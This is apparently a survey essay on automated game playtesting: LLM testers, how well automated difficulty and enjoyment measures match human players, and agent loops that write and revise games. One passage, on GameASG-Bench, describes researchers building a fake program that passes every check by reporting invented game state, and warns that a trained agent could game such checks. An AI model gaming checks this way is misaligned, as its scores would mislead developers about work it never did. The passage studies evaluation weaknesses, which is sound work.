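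*Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (Maniar and Banatt, November 2026) describes Buddy, a tester that Riot Games built from existing language models without training any of them. Maniar and Banatt tried it on an unpublished role-playing game, so the models couldn't have read a walkthrough. Buddy plays by issuing commands such as "talk to this character". When something goes wrong, it files a report giving the expected and observed results.

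The researchers planted one fault in each of 48 quests and also tested a clean version of each. Some faults broke the game, such as letting the player destroy an item needed later. Others were questionable design choices, such as making an essential item appear 0.5% of the time instead of 50%. Buddy had no access to the code or the list of faults. Another language model, which could see both, checked Buddy's reports.

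| Model playing the game | Planted faults found | Reports judged correct | Unplanned faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 of 48 | 91.7% | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 of 48 | 95.9% | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 of 48 | 98.5% | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31 of 48 | 89.3% | 10 |

The faults that the researchers hadn't planted are especially good evidence that Buddy is useful. But the judge only read the code and recordings, and didn't replay the game to confirm the reports. Even the best models missed 17 of the planted faults.

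Buddy can also help with retesting. After it completes a quest, another language model turns the recording into a script that repeats the important steps, and corrects the script until it works. Developers can then run the script on each new version of the game without paying for a language model. One script finished the whole game in 7.6 minutes. These scripts check that a quest can still be completed, which is simpler than checking that an exploit is gone.

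Maniar and Banatt acknowledge that their high-level commands leave some things untested. When Buddy sends the character somewhere, the game calculates the individual movements. Such a tester would probably miss the mid-air jump in the gate level, which depends on pressing a button during a single frame. An agent that learns through the ordinary controls has a better chance, but would still need an oracle to recognise the jump as a fault.

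## Whether automated measures agree with human players

When an automated tester completes a quest, developers learn that the quest can be completed, but not how many players will give up halfway or whether the rest will enjoy it. Researchers have tried to estimate both from formulas and from automated play, and some have checked their estimates against real players.

### Four questions about a level

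*On the Evaluation of Procedural Level Generation Systems* (2024) lists the ways in which researchers assess level generators, from solvability checks to questionnaires. Many of them address one of four questions, which need different evidence:

| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Can players complete the level? | One successful run, with the rules and controls that players will have |
| How hard is it? | Many attempts by the people who will play it, or by agents that fail where those people fail |
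| Are the levels varied? | A large sample of levels, compared on features that players would notice |
| Do people enjoy it? | The reactions of people who have played it |

Failing the first check is informative because an impossible level will disappoint nearly everyone, but passing it is much less informative. Suppose 40% of a generator's levels are impossible and people enjoy a tenth of the others. Discarding the impossible levels raises the share of enjoyable ones from 6% to only 10%. The folded corridor and the guessing game with eight pairs of doors would both pass the check.

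What players do can also be a poor guide to what they enjoy. King, the developer of the puzzle game *Candy Crush Saga*, said in a conference talk that level 65 had earned more money than any other level and had also caused the most *churn*, meaning that players stopped playing. An evaluator that counted purchases would have ranked the level first, even though it was too hard, according to mobilegamer.biz's *How King defines a ‘good’ Candy Crush Saga level*.

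### Formulas and player ratings

Mariño, Reis and Lelis (2015), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Evaluation Metrics of Procedurally Generated Mario Levels*, tested four formulas that researchers often used in place of players:

- *Leniency* estimates how easy a level is. It adds 1 for each power-up, and subtracts 1 for each enemy and 0.5 for each gap, cannon or flower tube. It then subtracts the average width of the gaps.
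- *Linearity* is how closely the platforms and hills follow a straight line.
- *Density* is the average number of hills stacked at the same point along the level.
- *Compression distance* is how much the structures of two levels differ.

Thirty-seven people each played one level from each of four generators and rated the levels for enjoyment, looks and difficulty. None of the formulas correlated with enjoyment. Leniency correlated weakly with difficulty (0.199), and linearity correlated weakly with looks (0.18), where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

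Two of the generators scored almost the same on all four formulas, but players enjoyed one of them significantly more. Both built levels from short pieces. The more popular one arranged these pieces so that difficulty rose to a peak and then fell, while the other put hard and easy pieces in random order. Leniency, linearity and density are totals or averages over the whole level, so rearranging the pieces hardly affects them.

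The result for difficulty may understate how well the leniency measure agrees with human players. Mariño and colleagues had tuned the generators to produce levels of about equal difficulty, so there was less variation to measure.

*Understanding Mario* (Summerville, Mariño and colleagues, 2017) tested 89 measures on a larger set of 2,715 ratings, which volunteers had given to 1,437 very short levels. Two volunteers had rated the same 453 levels, and one of them had rated 38 levels twice, so the researchers could also check how well people agreed with each other and with themselves.

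| | Best single measure | Two people | One person, twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Enjoyment | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Looks | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The number of enemies was the best measure of both difficulty and enjoyment, with a correlation of 0.42 for enjoyment. The paper treats the correlation between two people's ratings, 0.45 for enjoyment, as an upper bound, but this is too low. If each person's rating combines a shared judgement with some variation of their own, a measure that captured the shared judgement exactly would correlate with either person's ratings at √0.45, or about 0.67.

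The enemy count may also work less well on other levels, because all the levels tested came from one generator, which seems to make levels harder mainly by adding enemies. Counting enemies could be useless in a game whose difficulty comes from wide gaps.

### Predicting who passes and who leaves

King wanted to know how hard a new *Candy Crush* level was before releasing it. In 2018, Stefan Freyr Gudmundsson and colleagues trained a neural network on records of people's play to predict the move a person would make in a given position. They then had the network play new levels and used its success rate to estimate difficulty. Slides on King's system by Asadi (2019) compare this rate with that of real players.

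This method needs many records, which an unreleased game does not have. In *Predicting Game Difficulty and Engagement Using AI Players*, Roohi, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2021) instead used agents trained by reinforcement learning. They had data on 95,266 people playing the first 168 levels of *Angry Birds Dream Blast*, another matching game. A person's pass rate on a level was one divided by the number of attempts, so someone who passed on the third try had a pass rate of one third. The churn rate was the share of a level's players who stopped playing for at least a week after trying it.

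The researchers trained an agent on each level and ran it 1,000 times. Its pass rate had a rank correlation of 0.80 with that of human players, so the two measures put the levels in nearly the same order. The number of moves the agent had left correlated better with human results when the researchers used only its best 15% of runs, perhaps because its long, fumbling runs don't resemble how any person plays.

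The agent almost never won on the five hardest levels, so its results couldn't show which of them was hardest. Adding a tree search raised its pass rate on those levels to between 15% and 60%. Using the tree search together with the selected runs reduced the typical error in predicting human pass rates from about 14 percentage points to 12.

Churn also depends on who is still playing. By level 150, most impatient players have already left, so a hard level may drive away fewer people than an equally hard one near the start. The researchers therefore simulated a population of players who varied in skill, persistence and tendency to get bored, and removed those who quit. This cut the squared error in predicting churn by almost half, whereas changing the agent made little difference.

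Roohi and colleagues fitted their model to human data from some levels of a game and tested its predictions on other levels of the same game. The results therefore support using the model for new levels of that game more than for a different game.

### When the best player is the worst guide

In *Wordle*, players have six guesses to find a five-letter word, and after each guess the game marks which letters are right. In *LLMs May Not Be Human-Level Players, But They Can Be Testers*, Xiao and Yang (2024) raised the limit to 12 guesses and gave 529 puzzles to a solver program and two language models that are now several years old. They compared the results with real players' averages.

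| Player | Average guesses | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Solver program | 3.55 | 0.075 |
| People | 3.97 | |
| GPT-4 with strategy advice | 5.12 | 0.624 |
| GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning | 6.80 | 0.435 |
| GPT-4 with the rules only | 7.79 | 0.259 |
| GPT-3.5 with the rules only | 9.35 | 0.237 |

The solver played best, but its scores were the least accurate measure of how hard a puzzle was for people. It eliminates every word that doesn't fit the clues and then works out which letters are most likely, so an obscure word is presumably no harder for it than a familiar one. The scoring method may also explain part of the difference in accuracy. The solver ran once per puzzle and scored a whole number of guesses, while the language models' scores were averages of 20 runs, which can reflect smaller differences between puzzles.

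Among the language models, those that played better agreed more with people, and Xiao and Yang recommend using the most capable model available. But even their best model needed more guesses than people did. Current models that play better than people might agree with them less.

Xiao and Yang also had agents fight the bosses in *Slay the Spire*, a card game. GPT-4's remaining health correlated with people's win rates at 0.871 in the first act and 0.710 in the second. For an expert program that finished with nearly as much health, the correlations were only 0.742 and 0.482. Because each act has only three possible bosses, each correlation rests on 60 fights but only three human win rates. It therefore shows little more than whether the agent did worse against the bosses that people lost to more often.

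An automated player that always wins or always loses can't distinguish easy levels from hard ones. Even if a player is of average strength, what is difficult for it can differ from what is difficult for people. *RuleSmith*, which uses language models to balance a strategy game, shows that even weak players can be useful for some purposes. Three of its authors won 48 of 60 games against the larger model they tested and 55 of 60 against the smaller one. Yet when people played each other, one side won 32 of 60 games, which is close to even. With so few games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 65%.

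### Making agents play like people

The simplest method is to limit what an agent can do. RAID's hockey players, for example, could act only once every five frames. Other researchers add small errors to an agent's controls, which favors a safe route over a fast one along a narrow ledge.

Imitation can also reproduce habits that nobody thought to list. But the *Candy Crush* bot picks the move a person would most probably make, according to a report by WN Hub, and this can remove human mistakes. If people see the winning move 60% of the time, a bot that always makes the most common move will never miss it. The bot would keep the mistakes if it chose each move as often as people do.

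An average player may also not resemble any real player. Anghileri (2018), in a thesis written with King, trained separate agents on different groups of *Candy Crush* players. When there are no play records to learn from, researchers can invent *personas*, or styles of play, and give each its own goals. In the gate level, one persona might run straight for the flag while another collects everything on the way. *Generating Game Levels of Diverse Behaviour Engagement* (2022) examines whether levels made with one persona are more engaging for players who share it.

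Language models can take on a persona from a written description. In *Free Lunch for User Experience* (2025), such agents matched their assigned personality profiles by up to 82.5%. This shows that the agents can stay in character, which is easier than predicting what a real person with that profile would do. The paper acknowledges that they may miss some nuances of human behaviour.

Another way to check an agent is to ask people whether it seems human. In the Navigation Turing Test, which Microsoft researchers proposed in 2021, judges watch videos of a person and an agent finding their way through a 3D game and decide which looks more human. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 15 people played against three kinds of agent. Nine said the most human-like was the one that combined a language model with reinforcement learning, but no agent's average human-likeness rating was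 above neutral.

An agent that moves like a human player does not necessarily predict how difficult a game is for people. It could walk up to a locked gate convincingly and then find the key far sooner than most people would. To predict difficulty, an agent has to get stuck in the same places as people, but its movements do not need to look human.

### Language models as critics

Language models can also fill in a questionnaire after playing a game. In *Movie2Game-Bench*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three models play browser games using only the screen, mouse and keyboard. Fourteen models, including these three, had written the games. The three models then rated 24 aspects of each game, such as its controls, pacing and story. Ten people played 100 of the games, one person per game, and answered the same questions without seeing the models' scores.

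| Player | Rank correlation with people | Average score compared with people's (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.38 | 1.2 higher |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.53 | 11.5 higher |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.61 | 20.6 higher |
| Average of all three | 0.60 | 11.1 higher |

DeepSeek's average score was closest to the human players', but it was the worst at ranking the games. Gemini ranked them best but scored them far too high. Gemini is therefore a good choice for picking the better of two games, but its score is not a reliable way to decide whether either is good enough to release.

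Xie and colleagues left a separate question about overall enjoyment out of the total, so the correlation of 0.60 isn't direct evidence about fun. Because only one person rated each game, nobody knows how well two people would have agreed.

Agreement on visual quality seems easier to reach. In *SWE-Game* (2026), a model's ratings of visual quality had a rank correlation of 0.829 with people's ratings on 200 video clips. The model and the people judged the same clips, whereas two players of the same game may see different things.

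Agreement among several language models is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models may share a preference that people don't have. *PREFER* (2026) found that language models shared patterns in how they ranked games but differed in which aspects of play accompanied a high overall rating. *MeepleLM* (2026), a virtual playtester for board games, uses personas to give a range of opinions, but these still need to be checked against the opinions of the players the personas represent.

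### Plotting what a generator can make

Finding out whether a generator repeats itself requires comparing its levels with each other. In 2010, Gillian Smith and Jim Whitehead introduced *expressive range analysis*, which scores a large sample of levels on a few measures and plots the scores. *A Comparative Evaluation of Procedural Level Generators* used six such measures to compare seven Mario generators with the original game.

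Suppose a generator makes 100 versions of the gate level. One axis is leniency, without the adjustment for gap width, and the other is whether the ground is flat or hilly. A level with two power-ups, three enemies and four gaps has a leniency of 2 − 3 − 2 = −3, so it goes in the middle column.

| | Leniency below −4 | −4 to 0 | Above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilly | 16 | 18 | 15 |
| Flat | 17 | 19 | 15 |

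The even spread of levels makes the generator look varied, but the levels could still all be alike in the way that matters most to this designer. Suppose the key lies in the runner's path in all 100 levels, so the player never has to turn back. If the designer replaced leniency with the number of steps the player walks back for the key, every level would land in the column for zero.

A plot can also hide differences. In *Super Mario as a String* (2016), two versions of a generator had the same average score for how closely their levels followed a straight line, but 96% of one version's levels were completable, compared with 67% of the other's. Plotting every pair of measures, as that paper does, helps reveal such differences, but only in the features being measured. *The Right Variety* (2023) covers methods for choosing which features to measure.

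*Towards Objective Metrics for Procedurally Generated Video Game Levels* (Beukman, James and Cleghorn, 2022) compares levels by what a planning agent does in them instead of how they look. Its measure, edit distance, is the number of changes needed to turn one list of actions into another. Two levels with different scenery but the same sequence of runs and jumps have a distance of zero. The result still depends on the agent. An agent that can use the mid-air jump might cross every gate in the same way, and the measure would then rate levels as similar even if people would play them differently.

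### The case for and against automated measures

Formulas need little enough computing to be applied to thousands of levels. Even Mariño and colleagues recommend them for early exploration, and note that to test variety with people, each person would have to play many levels from every generator. Agents need more computing. Roohi and colleagues needed about ten hours of it per level to compare their search methods, and testing with a few volunteers might have been faster.

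Every measure in these studies needed human data to show that it worked, but once a measure has been tested, developers don't have to ask people about every level. A company with thousands of similar levels can check the measure on a few hundred and use it on the rest. Using a measure on a new kind of game is much riskier. Cheng's PlayCraft, for instance, relies on the assumption that its agent learns in a similar way to people.

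A greater danger arises when a generator optimises the measure. Players tended to enjoy the short Mario levels more when they had more enemies, but no level had more than 15. A generator rewarded for adding enemies could put in 50. The correlation provides no evidence about levels with that many, and enjoyment probably falls once a game gets too hard. In *Large Language Models as Pokémon Battle Agents* (2025), people found the stronger opponent harder but not always more enjoyable. Developers can reduce the danger by setting a target within the tested range instead of rewarding ever higher values. They would still need new ratings from players, because the generator may reach the target with levels unlike any that people have rated.

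Human ratings also contain errors. Some of the Mario volunteers gave obviously easy levels the highest difficulty score, perhaps because they had misread the scale. A formula gives the same level the same score every time. However, random errors tend to cancel out as more people rate a level, whereas rerunning a formula that leaves out the order of enemies doesn't correct the omission.

The evidence is strongest for using automated measures to rank similar levels by difficulty, so they are a sensible way to decide which levels people should test first. Testers should also play a few of the lowest-ranked levels to check whether the measures are filtering out good ones.

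## Agents that write whole games and revise them after playing

Automated play can do more than rank finished levels. Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, can write a complete game and use a record of play to improve it. The usual loop has four steps:

1. A person describes a game in words.
2. A writing agent produces the rules, levels and pictures.
3. A playing agent tries the game and reports what happened.
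4. The writing agent reads the report and revises the game, and the loop returns to step 3.

A report can contain more information than a reward. A solve rate of zero on the gate level doesn't show why the player failed, but a report can describe a locked gate with no key in sight. The writing agent then has to decide whether this is a fault. The designer wanted the player to get stuck there and turn back, so an agent that put the key beside the gate would ruin the level.

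Because the agent writes the rules as well as the levels, it can also introduce the very flaw that its levels depend on.

### A compiler and a solver

*ScriptDoctor* (Earle, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) connects a language model to PuzzleScript, a small programming language for grid-based puzzle games. The compiler, which turns the model's code into a running game, reports any errors. If the game compiles, a breadth-first search plays each level, trying every one-move sequence, then every two-move sequence and so on, until it finds a solution or has examined a million positions. The model receives the results and tries again, up to ten times, until every level has a solution of more than ten moves.

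When GPT-4o had some human-made games in its prompt, 16 of 20 attempts produced a game that compiled. Eleven had at least one solvable level, but only one met the full standard. Without the human-made games, only five compiled. When the solver's output showed that a level was too easy, the model often only added a few rows or some scattered obstacles.

The researchers measured complexity by the number of positions the solver searched. They noticed that the most complex games tended to be solvable or complex despite broken rules, or even because of them. In one game, the player moves a wizard and a rogue at the same time. The wizard teleports through distant walls but destroys adjacent ones without moving. The solver shifted the rogue relative to the wizard by breaking walls, until one last move put both on their targets.

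The compiler and solver worked correctly, but neither could check whether the wizard behaved as intended. Earle and colleagues suggest showing a vision-language model the frames in which each rule took effect so it can look for faults.

### Playing from the screen alone

*GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Play2Code, a system released in May 2026 that gives the playing agent much the same access to the game as a person would have. The player sees screenshots and uses a mouse and keyboard. The writing agent also gives it a guide to the game's controls and goals. The player can't read the code, the game's internal variables or the error log.

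After playing, the player agent returns a summary and a list of suggested repairs, which the writing agent may ignore. The loop runs for at most five rounds and stops early if the player is confident that the game works. On average it took 3.24 rounds.

To score the results, the researchers wrote requests for 200 browser games, each with a rubric listing what should happen during play. A separate agent, running GPT-5.5, played each finished game and marked every rubric item pass or fail. Play2Code's own player never received the rubric, so it couldn't coach the writing agent to pass the test. The table averages results for three language models.

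| Method | What the writing agent learns between versions | Rubric items passed |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | Nothing | 29.7% |
| OpenGame | Whether the game builds and runs | 52.2% |
| Play2Code | What happened when an agent played | 66.8% |

Play2Code also keeps notes from one game to the next, so playing isn't the only reason for its lead over OpenGame. A more direct test of playing kept the notes but removed the player, leaving the writing agent to check its own code. With GPT-5.4, this change lowered the pass rate from 72.3% to 58.7%.

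The scoring agent agreed with people on 87.9% of rubric items, and people agreed with each other on 91.4%. This strongly supports the scores, but the rubrics contain only things that a player can observe, such as "The spawn rate increases each wave." They exclude criteria such as whether the difficulty felt right, so a dull game could pass every item.

Huang and colleagues also had people replace the playing agent for 50 of the games. The games improved more with human reports than with the agent's in every round, and the difference was largest in the later rounds, when people were still finding subtle faults that the agent missed.

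### GameCraft-Bench

Browser games are fairly simple to build. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GameCraft-Bench*, set 140 tasks in Godot, a free game engine that developers also use for commercial games. An agent has to deliver a complete project, along with recordings of mouse and keyboard input that demonstrate it. The test program replays the input, captures two frames per second, and gives them to a vision-language model with a rubric that the writing agent has not seen. The default score is

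score = B × (0.15M + 0.35D + 0.15V + 0.35A)

B is 1 if the game launches and has a usable recording, and 0 otherwise. M measures the basic mechanics, D the depth of content, V how clearly the screen shows what is happening, and A the art. A game with perfect mechanics and a perfectly clear screen, but no depth or art, would score 30%.

In June 2026, the best agent used Claude Opus 4.7 and scored 41.46%. It got 55.34% for mechanics but 36.86% for art. An agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 2.15%, largely because it often failed to supply usable recordings.

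Scores have risen quickly since then, but comparing them between papers is risky. The coding tool Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 39.49% in the original test and 50.26 when Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran it with a different judge in *RSIGame*.

The choice of recordings also affects the score. In *Playfulness as Feedback for Agentic Game Development*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined a boxing game that scored 59.1 with seven recordings. Leaving out the two that showed training scenes raised the score to 60.7 without any change to the game, because the art score is an average over the recordings.

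They found a larger gap in another test, GameASG-Bench, which checks browser games mainly through the information that the games report about themselves. For a task about running a fast-food restaurant, they wrote a program that displayed ten coloured blocks and a moving bar. It reported invented customers and food to the test and passed all 20 checks, while a real game passed 19. They built this fake on purpose, so it doesn't show that writing agents cheat this way. But a designing agent trained on those checks could get a perfect score without making a game.

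### Players written as programs

In *Recursive Game Creator* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, October 2026), the playing agent writes programs that play the game. These programs, which the researchers call policies, read the game's internal state and choose actions through its programming interface. One policy might hurry to the end while another explores optional areas. Each can run many times without a language model choosing every action.

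A reviewing agent then studies the records along with screenshots. It compares the new version with the old one, without knowing which is which, and chooses the one to keep. Its comments go to a designing agent, which plans the next revision for a building agent to carry out.

On 45 GameCraft-Bench tasks, the system scored 72.70 after one round, 75.35 after two and 77.89 after three. GPT-6 Astra, the model it uses, scored 71.26 without the loop. On GameASG-Bench, the loop raised the number of completed tasks from 9 to 25 out of 47. However, the same model completed 26 without the loop at a higher reasoning setting, so more reasoning may achieve much of what the loop does on that test.

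The two kinds of player are likely to miss different faults:

| | Play2Code | Recursive Game Creator |
|---|---|---|
| The player observes | The screen | The game's internal state and events |
| It acts through | Mouse and keyboard | A programming interface |
| Each action comes from | A language model | A program that a language model wrote |

If the key in the gate level were the same colour as the ledge, a program that read its coordinates would collect it easily, but a person or a program that played from the screen might never find it. Recursive Game Creator relies on its reviewer to notice such problems in the screenshots. However, a program can press a button on an exact frame, so it has a better chance of finding the mid-air jump.

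Programs also require the language model to process less text. Mao and colleagues compared both approaches on ten games, using the same model. When the model chose actions directly, it triggered 83.9% of a list of game events and used about a million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, per game. Its programs triggered 80.4% with about a fifth of the tokens. Giving the model notes from earlier play before it wrote the programs closed the gap in events and used slightly more tokens.

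### Where training remains

Neither Play2Code nor Recursive Game Creator changes a model's weights during the loop. The model writes each new version of the game with more reports in its input. This avoids much of the work required by systems like Mechanic Maker 2.0, which had to train new agents for every rule.

Some systems still use reinforcement learning to train the player. In *Fly, Fail, Fix* (Cheng, 2025), an already trained agent plays *Flappy Bird*. A language model then changes the gaps, spacing and speed of the pipes to bring the agent's score closer to a target.

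Wu and colleagues trained the writing agent instead. Their system, RSIGame, collected records of successful planning, building and repair, and they trained a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, to imitate those records. The model's first-attempt score on GameCraft-Bench rose from 37.07 to 48.22. This is supervised learning, so the model didn't learn from a reward.

Training an agent to play a single game may no longer be worth the effort. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) reports that training a model's weights on one game brought only modest gains, while a program that the model wrote and revised improved after a few runs. However, *PuzzleJAX* (Earle, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple search was surprisingly competitive with both reinforcement learning and language models in a preliminary comparison on PuzzleScript games.

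### When repairs run out

Fault reports help most when a game has many faults. Wu and colleagues found that Play2Code raised the score of games written by a weaker model, GLM-5.3-Flash, from 29.46 to 38.59, but raised the score of GPT-5.5's games only from 50.26 to 50.74. *RSIAgent* (2026) reports that Play2Code can make good games worse. Both results come from researchers testing a rival to their own system, but the results agree.

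Mao and colleagues tested a possible remedy, in which the agent first sets a new goal for the game, such as an extra mechanic or richer scenery. They used 15 games that had already been through a round of repairs, with an average score of 56.59. Setting new goals raised the average to 58.21, while more repairs with the same budget raised it to 56.63. This approach requires the agent to decide what would make the game better, which it can't determine from a list of faults alone.

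### PlayCraft

PlayCraft, published in November 2026, is designed to make games that reward practice. Cheng started with ten browser games. Five were versions of *Flappy Bird*, *T-Rex Runner*, *Breakout*, *Snake* and *Pac-Man*. The other five, all in 3D, came from written prompts: *Space Shooter*, *Drone Delivery*, *Desert Racing*, *Archery Hunting* and *Robotic Arm*.

In the playing stage, the model GPT-6.1 Sol plays ten episodes of up to 60 seconds each. For each second of play, it receives five frames and plans 50 short control actions for the next second, while the game is paused. The game resets between episodes, but the model keeps its memory. After each episode, the model writes a report on its progress, its main decisions, anything confusing and what it learned.

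In the crafting stage, another agent running the same model reads the reports. It estimates how a beginner, an intermediate player and an expert would score, and compares the estimates with a target in which beginners get 10% to 30% of an expert's score and intermediate players get 50% to 70%. The agent then proposes changes, writes the code and tests it. PlayCraft revised each game three times this way.

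The reports helped find faults. In *Drone Delivery*, the player reported that coasting for a long time could stall its progress. The crafting agent traced this to a speed limit in the code that could slow the drone abruptly when it entered a headwind, and made the drone lose speed gradually instead.

Playtesting also exposed an unintended solution in *Archery Hunting*. The crafting agent had made targets flee from noise to give players a reason to take quiet, careful shots. The player went back to chasing targets and shooting at full strength, which still worked because the targets had to cross open ground. The next revision put the targets' escape routes under cover.

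### Learning gain

Cheng evaluated the games with new players that had no memory of earlier runs. There were three player strengths, with three runs of ten episodes at each, so every version of a game had 90 results. The main measure is

learning gain = 100 × (z_late − z_early)

where z_early is the average score in episodes 1 to 3 and z_late is the average in episodes 8 to 10. Before taking the averages, Cheng divided every score by the highest of the 90.

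Suppose the highest score is 200. A player scores 30, 50 and 40 in the first three episodes, an average of 40, so z_early is 40 / 200 = 0.2. In the last three it scores 90, 110 and 100, an average of 100, so z_late is 100 / 200 = 0.5. The learning gain is 100 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 30 points.

Cheng compared PlayCraft with two other ways of revising the games, which had the same targets and number of revisions. One only analysed the code, and the other used programs that read the game's internal state, much like those in Recursive Game Creator. The table gives the average learning gain over the ten games.

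| Player strength | Original games | Code analysis | Program players | PlayCraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11.0 | 7.4 | 12.3 | 13.7 |
| Medium | 17.5 | 23.5 | 16.2 | 31.5 |
| High | 12.4 | 16.1 | 22.3 | 34.3 |

PlayCraft had the highest average at every strength and beat the original in eight or nine of the ten games each time. The size of the improvement depended heavily on a few games. At high strength, *T-Rex Runner* went from −6.0 to 70.3, which accounts for over a third of the average increase. At low strength, PlayCraft's advantage was small, and it practically tied with the original games on a second measure, the slope of a line through all ten scores.

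*Robotic Arm* was the clearest failure. The player picks up cans with a mechanical gripper and places them on a platform. The original game already had a learning gain of 48.4 at medium strength, because players soon found a reliable routine. PlayCraft made the wrist sway under load, varied the cans' starting positions and later made the platform rotate. Players kept missing grips and dropping cans even after they had learned to place them, and the gain fell to 16.1. At high strength, the gain fell from 47.2 to 20.2.

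Other revisions suited only some players. *Drone Delivery* improved for players of medium and high strength, but at low strength its gain fell from 28.8 to 9.9 because players usually crashed or ran out of battery before the second delivery. *Pac-Man* improved at low strength, but its gain fell from 22.6 to 3.1 at high strength.

### Would people enjoy these games more?

In most of the revised games, software agents improved more over ten attempts. To conclude that people would enjoy these games more, one has to assume that they would improve in a similar way and find the improvement fun. No people played the games in the study, and Cheng acknowledges that the resemblance between agents and people is unverified.

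The second assumption is that learnability can stand in for fun, an older idea with the same counterexamples. A game that makes players memorise 200 arrows could have a very high learning gain, and so could a game with a confusing start. Suppose players of the original game improve from 50% of the best score to 70%, a gain of 20 percentage points. A revision that hides the controls might take them from 10% to 50%, a gain of 40 points, even though they score lower at both the start and the end. Cheng instructs the crafting agent to keep games clear, but the learning gain doesn't measure clarity.

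Dividing by the best score in each game puts games with different scoring systems on one scale, but it removes any information about whether players achieved more in the new version than in the old. A single lucky episode can also distort the learning gain. If one player in the worked example had scored 400, every other score would count for half as much, and the learning gain would drop from 30 to 15.

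Cheng defends the method by arguing that its player resembles a person more than earlier automated players did. A search agent can try thousands of moves in a copy of the game, and a network trained from scratch has no prior knowledge that spikes are usually dangerous. PlayCraft's player starts with general knowledge of games, sees only the screen, uses the ordinary controls and remembers its mistakes. It can also explain what confused it. These are good reasons to expect more useful reports, and PlayCraft's lead over the program players is consistent with that expectation.

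They are weaker reasons to expect the same learning curve. The game pauses while the model chooses its next actions, which removes much of what makes *Flappy Bird* hard for people. Cheng cites a test in which GPT-6 Astra passed 75% of a set of small games when they paused between decisions, but only 9% in real time. The player also chooses a full second of actions at once, so it can't correct a mistake as quickly as a person could. As the studies of human players found, an agent can play in a humanlike way and still have difficulty with different things than people do.

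There is limited evidence from people on other systems. Mao and colleagues showed 12 people clips from 30 games and asked them to rate how much they wanted to play each one from 1 to 5. Games from their full system averaged 3.56, compared with 2.32 for the first versions and 2.33 for Play2Code's revisions. But people may want to try a game after seeing a clip and still not enjoy it, and the better art the full system added may have raised its ratings. Chen and colleagues report that average playing time rose from 1.5 to 12.4 minutes over three rounds, but don't give the number of players.

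### Related models as designers and judges

In PlayCraft, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the reports, redesigned the games and played them in the medium and high evaluations. The low-strength player, GPT-6.1 Terra, belongs to the same family. The crafting agent may therefore have made games that suit the way these models learn. For example, it might add a rule that the player works out quickly because both models would think of the same rule. The smaller advantage with Terra fits this explanation, but it could also arise because a weaker player learns less.

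Fresh runs don't solve this problem, because a new player has the same habits even though it has no memory of the earlier games. The same model also designed the games for the two comparison methods, which makes it less likely that PlayCraft won only because a model prefers its own designs. But only PlayCraft based its revisions on reports from the same kind of player that later produced the scores.

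RSIGame has a similar overlap, since one Qwen model was the playtester, the benchmark judge and the starting point for the trained writing agent. The judge still scored GPT-5.5's revised games higher than the trained Qwen model's, at 64.53 to 61.38, but a bias toward Qwen could have narrowed the gap.

Huang and colleagues checked for this by having Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash judge the games that GPT-5.4 had written. Both ranked the three methods in the same order as GPT-5.5 had, with Play2Code first. Cheng could do the same by having models from other companies play the ten games. That would show whether the learning gains depend on one family of models, but not whether people would make similar gains. Calculating learning gain takes only the scores from ten attempts, so researchers could also measure it in people and ask them afterwards whether they wanted to play again.
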